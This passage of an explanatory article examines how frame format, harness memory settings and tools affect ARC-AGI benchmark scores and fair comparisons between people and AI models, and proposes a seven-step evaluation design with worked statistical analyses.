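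The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most 42 full frames.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

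In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning between turns and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the private games, in per cent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
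|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

More reasoning helped greatly with the standard harness but barely helped with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's treatment of the history probably mattered too.

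ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably refers to Astra with the adapter, because using so few actions would give a score well above 62.7%. Human players didn't have Astra's budget, which was $18,817 for the 99.9% result, or about $340 per game.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin points out, the two scores come from different harnesses. Astra's best score with the standard harness can be used to split the difference:

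**99.9 − 7.8 = (99.9 − 62.7) + (62.7 − 7.8) = 37.2 + 54.9**

The adapter added 37.2 points to Astra's best score, but Astra was already 54.9 points ahead of Sol with the standard harness. The title of Constantin's article is therefore overstated. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Better memory helped both models, but most of the difference between them remains without it.

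### Scores in December 2026

ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, now gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It also gives GPT-6.2 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-3 column mixes harnesses, so GPT-5.6's 7.8% from the standard harness appears in the same column as scores from the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores for three leading models:

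| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC Prize's list presumably comes from an adapter, since it is far above the standard score. Claude leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 leads with the adapter, so the choice of harness also affects which model ranks first.

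The conditions differ again in ARC Prize's annual competition, where systems are built for the benchmark and run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, a result that EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports.

Strong entries were also designed to use memory. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files so it could consult them after earlier text had left its context. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, but Frieder attributes this to many design choices together.

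### Does the format of the frames matter?

A score on these games depends on how easily a model reads each frame, what it remembers between turns, and how well it works out the rules. The large score increases for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from changes in memory. The published descriptions mention no change to the frames, so the increases don't show whether numbers are harder for models than pictures.

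ARC Prize argues in the technical report that neither how models perceive frames nor how they receive them limits their performance. As evidence, it cites a variant of the game TR87 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on the record of past frames, so a program could have found the objects for it. Python gave o3 similar help with the ConceptARC pictures. The TR87 result shows that a model with the right tools can get what it needs from frames given as numbers, but a model without those tools might still find the numbers hard to use.

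The newest scores are better evidence that reading boards as numbers isn't a serious obstacle for the strongest models. If Astra received the usual integer frames when it scored 99.9%, switching to pictures could have added only a tenth of a point. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which read the boards only as text. The model also had tools for searching and editing files in that run, so the rise from its official 30.2% isn't a format effect. Neither result shows how well the models would play from pictures alone.

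Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only the frame format, apart from Banwait's single trial. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that gets both a text grid and an image on every turn, which doesn't show how much either one helps. Human scores from integer frames are also missing. A person playing that way would have to compare up to 4,096 numbers with the previous 4,096 after every key press.

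Format could also account for part of the gain from better memory. Writing out every cell fills the history quickly, and a more compact format would let a model keep more turns before the harness deleted any. Models also translate the frames into their own formats. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote the workings of games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for the board. A model that loses its shorthand has to translate the numbers again, so some of the 37 points Astra gained with the adapter may come from doing this less often.

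### Should every model use the same harness?

ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles an unfamiliar problem without special preparation, like a person who walks into its testing centre. A harness designed by someone who knows the games may contain much of that person's thinking. The Duke harness illustrates this, because Opus 4.6 still scored 0.0% with it on another game, BP35. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A common harness is meant to exclude such help and test every company's model under the same conditions.

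OpenAI replies that it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The objection to hand-built harnesses is much weaker for settings that nobody designed for ARC. A common harness may also favor some models over others. The technology news site The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

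For a comparison with people, the adapter seems the better choice, since participants could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. It still doesn't match human memory exactly, because people forget things and some harnesses give a model a perfect record. For example, a system by Alexis Fox and colleagues, which won the competition's prize for best paper, lets a model use code to search everything it has seen and done. Even if memory matched exactly, people would still be looking at colours while models read numbers, and whether that is fair depends on what the comparison is for.

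One advantage of the standard harness for comparing models is that outsiders can read the notes a model carries forward, while the reasoning an adapter preserves is hidden from them. But a model may score low with the standard harness because it is bad at choosing what to write down, even if it had already found the rules.

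## Which format makes a comparison between people and models fair?

No format is fair for every purpose. An evaluator can give people and models the same format, give each the format that suits it best, or use the format of some real job. Each standard supports a different claim, and the standards can disagree about who is ahead. These are the ConceptARC scores of people and o3, without Python:

| Standard | People (%) | o3 (%) | Result |
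|---|---|---|---|
| Same format, pictures | 73.0 | 5.6 | People ahead by 67.4 points |
| Same format, digits | Not tested | 77.1 | Unknown |
| Best format for each | 73.0 (pictures) | 77.1 (digits) | o3 ahead by 4.1 points |
| Format of the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |

The third row is the usual mismatched comparison, so it can't show that o3 reasons better than people from the same material. It is a reasonable comparison of what each can do in favourable conditions, provided that people do best with pictures and o3 does best with digits.

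### The same format for both

This standard supports claims about particular material, such as "o3 solves these pictures less often than people do". Its advantage is that a difference in input cannot explain the gap between people and models.

Using the same format for people and models misleads when readers treat the result as a measure of reasoning. If people did badly on ARC tasks presented as JSON, many would probably have lost track of the columns, and a model trained on thousands of such files would look like the better reasoner. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, offers a parallel from research on learning. Experimenters reward rodents with water, children with stickers and adults with money. Paying all three in dollars would treat them identically, but it wouldn't motivate the rodents, so experimenters would learn little about how well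 rodents learn.

### The best format for each

Claims about competence need a format that lets the solver show what it can do. Firestone gives the example of a baby who drops a favourite toy, apparently unaware that it will fall. In puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seem to know something about gravity that their handling of toys doesn't reveal.

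A suitable format also makes failure more informative. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't start talking, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence about his capacity for language than his failure to speak.

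The danger is that the best format may contain part of the solution. Take the small puzzle in which a coloured cell fills its whole column. This is its first example written in two ways, with slashes between the lines:

```
Row by row          0 1 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0   →   0 1 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 1 0
Column by column    0 0 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 0   →   0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 0 0 0
```

Both versions contain the same information, but in the second the solver only has to fill the line that contains a 1. An evaluator who knew the rule and chose this layout to help a model would have done some of the model's reasoning for it. Writing every puzzle column by column would be less of a problem, because it would make rules about rows harder.

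Shah and colleagues recommend that an adapted task keep the original's tempting wrong answers, range of difficulty and relations between parts. Even then, the comparison can favor the model if an evaluator tries ten layouts on the model and one on people, then reports the best score of each, because the model has had ten chances to be lucky. The opposite bias is to score other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

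### The format of the job

A company that wants to use a model to check scanned forms should test it on scanned forms. The company needs to know how often the model fails and whether its staff would do better, but it doesn't need to know why the model fails.

Test scores can be a poor guide to how models behave in realistic tasks. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative. These were tests of attitudes, so the result may not carry over to reasoning. But Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a similar worry about professional exams. News of models passing the bar exam encourages people to trust them with legal work,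 and a US judge has since sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI model had made up.

A score in the format used at work misleads when someone treats it as a measure of general ability. Someone who watched a baby handle toys in its ordinary conditions, for example, would draw the wrong conclusion about its understanding of gravity. Working formats also change, so if a company replaces its scans with a spreadsheet, a model that was useless last month may become the best choice even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

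### Should people and models get the same puzzles or the same procedure?

Firestone describes three ways to make what he calls a species-fair comparison. The first is to give machines human limits. In one experiment, researchers looked for tiny changes to a photograph that would make image classifiers mistake a cat for a dog. When the photographs were first passed through a simulated human retina, the changes that caused this mistake also looked dog-like to people.

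A second way to make the comparison fair is to put people under the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers, which must choose from a fixed list of labels, give certain patterns of bars and swirls the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict.

The third route is to use different materials for people and models. Firestone seems to disagree here with Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), who say in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that conditions, instructions and procedures should be as close as possible. Their other four recommendations are to isolate the property of interest, separate necessary mechanisms from merely sufficient ones, test whether a finding generalises, and avoid judging everything from a human viewpoint.

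Yet both articles rely on the same experiment. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. Between the smallest recognisable version and the next one down, the share of people who recognised the image fell by 0.71 on average. The drop for machine vision on the same crops was only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that people use features that machines lack. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search but let a neural network choose which crops to keep, the network's drop was 0.99.

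Firestone takes this as a case for different materials, and Funke and colleagues take it as a case for matched conditions. They are both right, because the pictures differed while the procedure for choosing them was the same. The original comparison was lopsided for a simple reason: a search that stops where people start to fail guarantees some drop for people and guarantees nothing for machines. (The two large numbers are only roughly comparable, since one is a share of people and the other is a change in the probability that the network gave the right label.)

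Firestone and Funke and colleagues disagree more clearly about whether machines can judge if two shapes are the same. Firestone presents this as a difference between people and machines that remains even when the test is fair. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best of several networks was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues took a larger network, already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it on 28,000 images per problem. It reached high accuracy. They add that comparing the number of examples is itself unfair, because people already have a lifetime of visual experience. Firestone had limited his claim to the kinds of network tested, so the claim wasn't strictly false. But the comparison had passed all his checks for fairness, and the networks still failed because of something the checks didn't cover.

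### Which difficulties are beside the point?

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the term "auxiliary task demand" from research on children. It means a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning a sum into a word problem adds an auxiliary demand. Removing that demand makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic, which is different from making it more lenient.

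The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For digit matrices, they either had the model write the missing digits or checked whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other listed answers. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave a higher probability. The second, less demanding method usually produced higher scores, and in three of the four kinds of task its advantage was significantly larger for smaller models.

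Guessing could explain part of the result for digit matrices, since a weak model can pick the right option from a list by luck, but it can't explain the result for grammar, where both methods offered two choices. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes a similar problem with a test of whether models understand that someone can hold a false belief. A model that can't produce an answer in the required form may still give the right completion a higher probability.

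Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define an auxiliary demand as a feature of a task that lowers performance but is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They think researchers readily explain away a model's successes but take its failures at face value.

An early study found that people handled the grammar of sentences with several clauses nested inside each other better than models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

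Millière and Rathkopf conclude that people and models should face similar auxiliary demands. Giving both the same materials may not achieve this, because a step that is trivial for one solver may defeat another. On their view, testing both on JSON would be unfair to people for the same reason that testing both on pictures was unfair to o3.

They would also object to part of the ConceptARC analysis. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's method because people wouldn't use it, and argue that a method should be judged on whether it is general. Beger and colleagues set out to measure humanlike abstraction, so for them an unintended rule counts against a model's competence even when it fits every example. The two positions are closer in practice, because many of the unintended rules failed on the test grid and so weren't general either.

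Under either definition, an evaluator has to decide whether perception is part of reasoning before choosing a format for ARC. That decision determines whether reading a grid is independent of the ability being tested.

### How schools decide whether help is fair

Schools have faced this problem for decades. A mathematics question in complicated English is harder for pupils who are still learning the language, even if they know the mathematics. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant difficulty, where the construct is what the test is supposed to measure. An accommodation is a change, such as extra time or having the questions read aloud, that removes the difficulty for pupils who need it. Lovett (2025), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, says that appropriate accommodations make a test fairer in this way. But they also make the test less standardised, and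 Sireci, in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, calls an accommodated standardised test the "ultimate psychometric oxymoron".

If extra time helps everyone equally, it may just make the test easier. A fair accommodation should help pupils with the access problem much more than it helps others. This is a relaxed form of the interaction hypothesis, under which others should gain nothing. The National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) reviews the research on that hypothesis.

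The strict form of the hypothesis is probably too strong. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a literature review, found fairly consistent evidence that extra time helped pupils with disabilities more than others, and proposed revising the hypothesis. In *The Effects of Testing Accommodations on Students' Performances and Reactions to Testing*, 170 pupils took equivalent tests with and without accommodations. Scores were higher overall with accommodations, and the gain in reading was larger for pupils with disabilities.

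Giving a model text in place of a picture is an accommodation too. Its extra benefit to the model is

**[M(text) − M(image)] − [H(text) − H(image)]**

For o3 on ConceptARC, the first bracket is 77.1 − 5.6 = 71.5 points. Nobody has measured H(text), but it can't exceed 100%, so the second bracket is at most 100 − 73 = 27 points. The extra benefit is therefore at least 71.5 − 27 = 44.5 points, and it is more than 71.5 points if people do worse with digits than with images, as they surely would. So text easily passes the schools' test, whatever H(text) is.

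Passing this test isn't enough to make a format fair, because a file with the answers written in a code that only o3 could read would also pass. The test shows who benefits from a change, but someone still has to judge whether the difficulty the change removed was irrelevant.

A school also has evidence of a pupil's dyslexia from outside the exam. The claim that o3 needs text requires similar evidence, because it is circular to infer that need from a low score on pictures and then call the score unfair because of the need. Asking the model to copy out some grids would independently check whether it can read them.

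Switching Sun and colleagues' images of school mathematics problems to text raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 62.9 points but didn't help GPT-5.2. The small model could read the words in the images but was losing marks by skipping its working. A fair accommodation for poor reading would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show why the score rose.

NAGB, the board that sets policy for the US national school tests, has published advice to define precisely what a test is meant to measure and have experts consider how a change to the test affects that. The advice also mentions treating scores from tests taken with accommodations as separate from ordinary scores. For ARC, separate scores would mean publishing a picture score and a text score for each model and never ranking one against the other.

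### Do equal scores mean equal ability?

A comparison also assumes that the test measures the same thing in both groups. Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition, measurement invariance:

**F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)**

Here X is the set of answers, ξ the ability, g the group, and F the distribution of answers. Once a solver's ability is known, its group should not affect the distribution of its answers, so a person and a model of equal ability should have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

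When o3 received the ConceptARC grids as digits and could use Python, it beat people on the "Count" tasks but did far worse than they did on "Clean Up". This shouldn't happen if both sets of tasks measure one ability in the same way for everybody. The long answers that "Clean Up" requires may be partly responsible.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had answered. Each chatbot took the test 20 times. The average scores were close, about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but results on some questions differed widely. Question 20 was answered correctly by 55% of students and in every chatbot run, while question 22 was answered correctly by 66% of students and in 24% of chatbot runs. One of their methods, which adjusted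 for scores on the rest of the test, flagged ten of the 22 questions, four as easier for chatbots and six as easier for students.

Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students, so the statistics probably overstate how much evidence there is. The chatbots also took the test differently from the students, receiving all of it as a file and returning a list of answers. Even so, large gaps in both directions are hard to reconcile with one shared scale. *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) uses this mismatch to catch students who cheat with AI, by looking for unusual patterns of answers.

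Personality tests more clearly fail to give a fair comparison. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* summarises earlier work in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Models also aren't interchangeable with each other. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins (2026)* had four models answer a 44-item questionnaire as if they were particular people. When the models had only demographic details, between 16 and 22 of the items differed between any two models in how strongly they were related to the underlying traits.

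Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build tests for AI instead, though they accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Millière and Rathkopf are less strict and think human abilities are a sensible starting point, as long as nobody treats them as the only kind. Sühr and colleagues are right that a score on a human test needn't measure the same trait in a model, but such comparisons can still be useful. If a model solves more puzzles than a group of people did, that remains true whatever the puzzles measure, and it is enough information for many practical decisions.

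### When the solver changes the format

A person who sketches a JSON grid on squared paper and a model that writes a program to extract the colours from a picture both re-encode the puzzle, so they no longer reason from the format the evaluator chose.

Tools can matter as much as format. With Python, the gap between o3's text and picture scores on ConceptARC shrank from 71.5 points to 46.4, because o3 could use code to recover the grid. With Python available, extra reasoning effort also raised the picture score from 18.1% to 29.2%. Beger and colleagues report that models used the extra effort mainly to run more code.

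Whether this counts as part of the ability depends on the claim. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. The failure is informative if the question is about mental arithmetic, but not if it is about mathematics. Similarly, o3's 29.2% is a legitimate measure of how well it solves picture puzzles by any means, while its 5.6% is a better measure of how well it solves them by looking.

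Who does the converting also matters. If o3 writes a program to get the digits without being told to, that should count towards its result, just as thinking of using squared paper would count towards a person's. If the evaluator supplies the program, the model is in effect taking the text version. That is acceptable for a claim about finding rules, provided the program only reports the colour of each cell and doesn't also pick out the objects, which is part of solving the puzzle.

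If a model can use Python, people should have comparable help. A pencil isn't equivalent, because Python can also quickly test thousands of possible rules. A program that displays the JSON in colour would be a closer match. People would then see the ordinary ARC puzzle, and giving both sides the same format would put them at almost no disadvantage.

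## How should an evaluator control for format?

An evaluator can control for format by giving people and models the same problems in at least two formats and keeping everything else as similar as possible. Suppose the evaluator has written 100 new ARC-style puzzles and wants to know whether a model finds their rules more often than people do. The seven steps below follow the broad order of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, which goes from objectives to running the test to analysis and reporting.

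### Step 1: State the claim and what counts as part of the ability

How an evaluator should treat misread cells depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model solves coloured-grid puzzles better than people, reading the picture is part of the ability, so a low score caused by misreading is fair. But misreading is a source of error when the claim is that the model finds rules better than people, and the evaluator has to remove it or measure it separately.

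The evaluator should decide, and write down, which of these steps are part of the ability being tested: reading the grid, grouping its cells into objects, remembering the examples, and writing out the answer. If writing out 900 digits isn't part of it, the model needs an easier way to answer, such as editing a copy of the test grid as people do.

It also helps to write down what result would count against the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist covers whether a report gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the evaluator registered them before the test. For the 100 puzzles, the evaluator might write that the claim fails if people score higher than the model in either format.

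### Step 2: Build several encodings and convert them there and back

To check that two formats are informationally equivalent, the evaluator can convert every puzzle into the new format, convert it back using only the new version, and compare the result with the original cell by cell. Here are four ways of writing a 3×3 grid with one blue cell in the middle of the top row:

```
CSV                     0,1,0 / 0,0,0 / 0,0,0
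No row breaks           0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
Coordinates             blue at row 1, column 2
Coordinates with size   3 by 3, blue at row 1, column 2
```

An evaluator can recover the original grid from CSV, which separates cells with commas, or from the coordinates with the grid's size. Without row breaks, the nine cells could form a 3×3, 1×9 or 9×1 grid. The coordinates without the size fit any grid with at least two columns. A program can recover the grid from a picture by reading the colour at the centre of each cell, but someone who hasn't seen the original has to rebuild it from a story by hand.

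This check catches missing information but not hints. A description that lists every cell and then mentions that the grid is symmetrical would pass, even though it reveals a pattern the solver should have to find. To help prevent this, an evaluator can have somebody who doesn't know the rules write the conversion program, and apply the same program to every puzzle.

Testing one text encoding isn't enough, because the choice of encoding also affects scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system whose designer compared nine text encodings and chose CSV. Poor choices lowered performance by about 10% relative to CSV, and compact encodings that are hard for models to write, such as lists of coordinates, did much worse. A model that has trouble writing an encoding may score lower because of errors in writing the answer rather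 than in reading the puzzle. The evaluator can separate the two by varying the puzzle's format while keeping the answer's format the same.

### Step 3: Test reading separately

Before asking for any rules, the evaluator should ask both people and models some questions that can be answered without knowing a rule. How many rows and columns does this grid have? What colour is the cell in row 2, column 3? Can you copy the whole grid?

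Having the model copy the whole grid matters because a few questions about single cells can make a model that reads grids poorly seem accurate. A model that reads 99% of cells correctly will usually make at most one mistake on a test of 20 cells. If its mistakes are independent, it will copy a 10×10 grid perfectly only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 30×30 grid about 0.01% of the time.

Beger and colleagues looked for misreading after the models had answered, by inspecting their rules and answers on the ConceptARC images. With Python available, they found visual errors in 49% of the o3 answers they could judge, 60% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 77% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But they warn that a misread grid can produce what looks like a shortcut rule, so this method can't always distinguish bad reading from bad reasoning, a problem that a separate reading test avoids.

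A model that passes the reading test may still do worse in one format. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and Asano (2025) gave 15 models the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture. None answered consistently, even after controlling for errors in reading the text. Colour and resolution affected the answers, but font did not. Sun and colleagues found that font did matter, and Tang and colleagues found that colour and resolution hardly did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change in appearance is harmless just because it was harmless in another study.

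The evaluator should report one score for all puzzles and a second for only those the solver read correctly. The puzzles that a model reads correctly are probably the smaller and easier ones, so the second score alone would overstate its reasoning ability.

### Step 4: Give both formats to both kinds of solver

The main experiment should test both people and the model with pictures and with digits, giving four scores. The evaluator should assign each person one format at random. If people chose for themselves, programmers might prefer digits, and the two groups would then differ in more than format.

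No human participant should get the same puzzle twice, because someone who has solved it as a picture may remember the rule when it reappears as digits. The same applies to different puzzles that share a rule, as ConceptARC's test grids do in groups of three. A participant who gets one grid as a picture shouldn't get another from the same group as digits. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can take every puzzle in both formats, several times.

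Giving each person some puzzles as pictures and others as digits requires fewer people, but practice can carry over from one format to the other. For example, someone who has just solved five picture puzzles may start sketching the digit grids.

The full design isn't very expensive. If 400 people each attempt five puzzles, half of them with pictures and half with digits, each puzzle gets about ten attempts in each format. *H-ARC*, the large study of people on ARC, collected about as many attempts per task and paid each person $10. At that rate, the experiment would cost $4,000 before bonuses and fees, although people would probably take longer with digits and should be paid more for them. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than four times as much.

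Dropouts are a bigger danger because they can make the two groups incomparable. In *H-ARC*, 242 of the 946 people who started the evaluation tasks didn't finish, even though they saw coloured grids. If many more people dropped out of the group given digits, those who stayed would be unusually patient or able. The evaluator should report how many people left each group.

### Step 5: Shuffle the symbols

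Some puzzles should use unfamiliar symbols to show how much a score depends on practice with ARC's usual digits. A single substitution, such as the punctuation marks Beger and colleagues used, isn't enough because some sets of symbols may be harder than others.

There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to reassign the ten digits. The evaluator can draw a new one for each puzzle and keep it fixed within that puzzle. It would help to leave 0 as the background in half the puzzles and change it in the rest. If the score falls only when 0 changes, the solver was probably relying on 0 to mean empty. People in the digit group should get the same shuffled puzzles, and the picture group should get the same shuffle applied to the colours.

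### Step 6: Fix the conditions in advance

The evaluator should settle the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time limits and marking rules before seeing any results. They should try out different prompts on practice puzzles outside the set of 100, and test the instructions for human participants just as carefully. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend a small pilot to check that participants understand the task and that it isn't more tiring than expected.

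An evaluator who writes the human experiment and the model's prompt separately can introduce accidental differences between them. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating both from one specification, which contains the instructions, the materials and the possible responses. A researcher compares the result with the original experiment and corrects it until the two match, which takes about an hour per experiment. Wu, Wang and colleagues have converted 258 psychology experiments this way and tested 50 models on them. The best models' average answers matched people's about equally well on text experiments (R² = 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match) and image experiments (0.58). But the text and image experiments asked about different things, so these results don't show whether format made a difference.

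Two attempts can mean different things for humans and models. *H-ARC* told participants whether each attempt was right, so they could use a second attempt to correct the first. When ARC Prize gives a model two attempts, they are independent runs, so the model doesn't find out that its first answer was wrong. An evaluator who allows two attempts should give feedback to both humans and models, or to neither.

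### Step 7: Report every score

A report should give all four scores with their uncertainty, the score for each text encoding, and the required answer format. Reporting only the average or best score across encodings would hide how much the scores vary.

Evaluators should also report how they marked answers. Giving two scores, one that accepts correct grids in the wrong layout and one that rejects them, lets readers see how much the results depend on following layout instructions.

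The results for individual puzzles are also worth publishing, because totals can't show whether a model fails the same puzzles in both formats. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for doing so, and lists formatting artefacts among the things that can change a score without reflecting the intended ability.

### How to analyse the four scores

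A statistical model can separate the effects of solver and format:

**logit P(correct) = a + b(solver) + c(format) + d(solver × format) + item effect + participant effect**

P(correct) is the probability of a right answer, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P). Modeling the logit keeps the predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%. If the baseline is people with pictures, *a* is their logit, *b* is the change from people to the model when both have pictures, *c* is the change from pictures to digits for people, and *d* is the extra effect of digits on the model, beyond *c*.

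Here is an invented example:

| | Pictures | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% (odds 4) | 50% (odds 1) |
| Model | 90% (odds 9) | 75% (odds 3) |

The model outscores people by 10 points when both get pictures and by 25 when both get digits. The usual mixed comparison reverses this result because people get the easier format, pictures, while the model gets the harder one, digits. People then score 80% and the model 75%, so people appear to be 5 points ahead.

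The coefficients come straight from the odds:

**a = ln 4 ≈ 1.39**

**b = ln (9/4) ≈ 0.81**

**c = ln (1/4) ≈ −1.39**

**d = ln [(3/9) / (1/4)] = ln (4/3) ≈ 0.29**

Digits cut people's odds to a quarter and the model's odds to a third. *d* measures this small difference. If *d* were zero, digits would divide both solvers' odds by the same number, and the model would score 69% from digits. People would still lead by 11 points in the mixed comparison. A large format effect can therefore reverse the result of a comparison that doesn't control for format, even if the effect is the same for both solvers.

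The size of *d* also depends on the scale. Digits lower people's scores by 30 percentage points and the model's by only 15, but the two losses are similar when measured in odds. A report should therefore give the percentages alongside *d*.

The item effect allows for some puzzles being harder than others, and the participant effect for some people being better at them. Without these effects, the analysis would treat five answers from one person as if they came from five people, and it would make the results look too certain. In *H-ARC*, 34% of participants solved every evaluation task they tried and 17% solved none, so the differences between people are large. (The coefficients above leave out both effects. A fitted model would usually give somewhat larger ones, because they describe a particular person on a particular puzzle instead of the average.)

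Researchers already use statistical models like this. In *Fast and flexible*, an early study of people on ARC, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) included effects for participants and tasks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies a similar model to AI answers, with an effect for each prompt and a term for the interaction between modality and search. A comparison of people and AI across formats needs the features of both models.

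Unlike a sample of ten people, ten runs of one model support conclusions only about that model, not about models in general. A puzzle that is hard for people may also be easy for a model. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how difficult concepts were for people and for models. The analysis should therefore let each puzzle's difficulty differ between people and models by including a separate item effect for each kind of solver.

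*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models of this kind for AI evaluation. The evaluator also has to decide whether the claim covers only these 100 puzzles or similar puzzles too. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the paper, calls accuracy in the first case benchmark accuracy and in the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different set of puzzles might have been easier or harder, and two models can differ significantly on one measure but not on the other. A claim about finding rules is about puzzles in general, so it needs the wider margin of error.

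### Comparing one model's two formats

A simpler test is enough to find out whether format affects one model that has attempted every puzzle in both formats. Suppose it solves 72 of the 100 puzzles from digits and 60 from pictures (these figures are also invented):

| | Solved from pictures | Not solved from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from digits | 55 | 17 |
| Not solved from digits | 5 | 23 |

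McNemar's test ignores the 78 puzzles on which the two formats gave the same result. Of the other 22, the model solved 17 only from digits and 5 only from pictures. If format made no difference, each of the 22 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

**2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315 + 26,334) / 2²² ≈ 0.017**

The numbers in the bracket count the ways 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the 22 puzzles could fall on the smaller side. A result this uneven would be unusual if format didn't matter. The estimated effect is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21.

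An ordinary test that treated the scores as results from two separate sets of 100 puzzles would give a probability of about 0.07, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant. Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between puzzles. But an evaluator can't run the paired test from the totals alone. The model could also have scored 72 and 60 by solving 32 puzzles only from digits and 20 only from pictures, and then the probability would be about 0.13.

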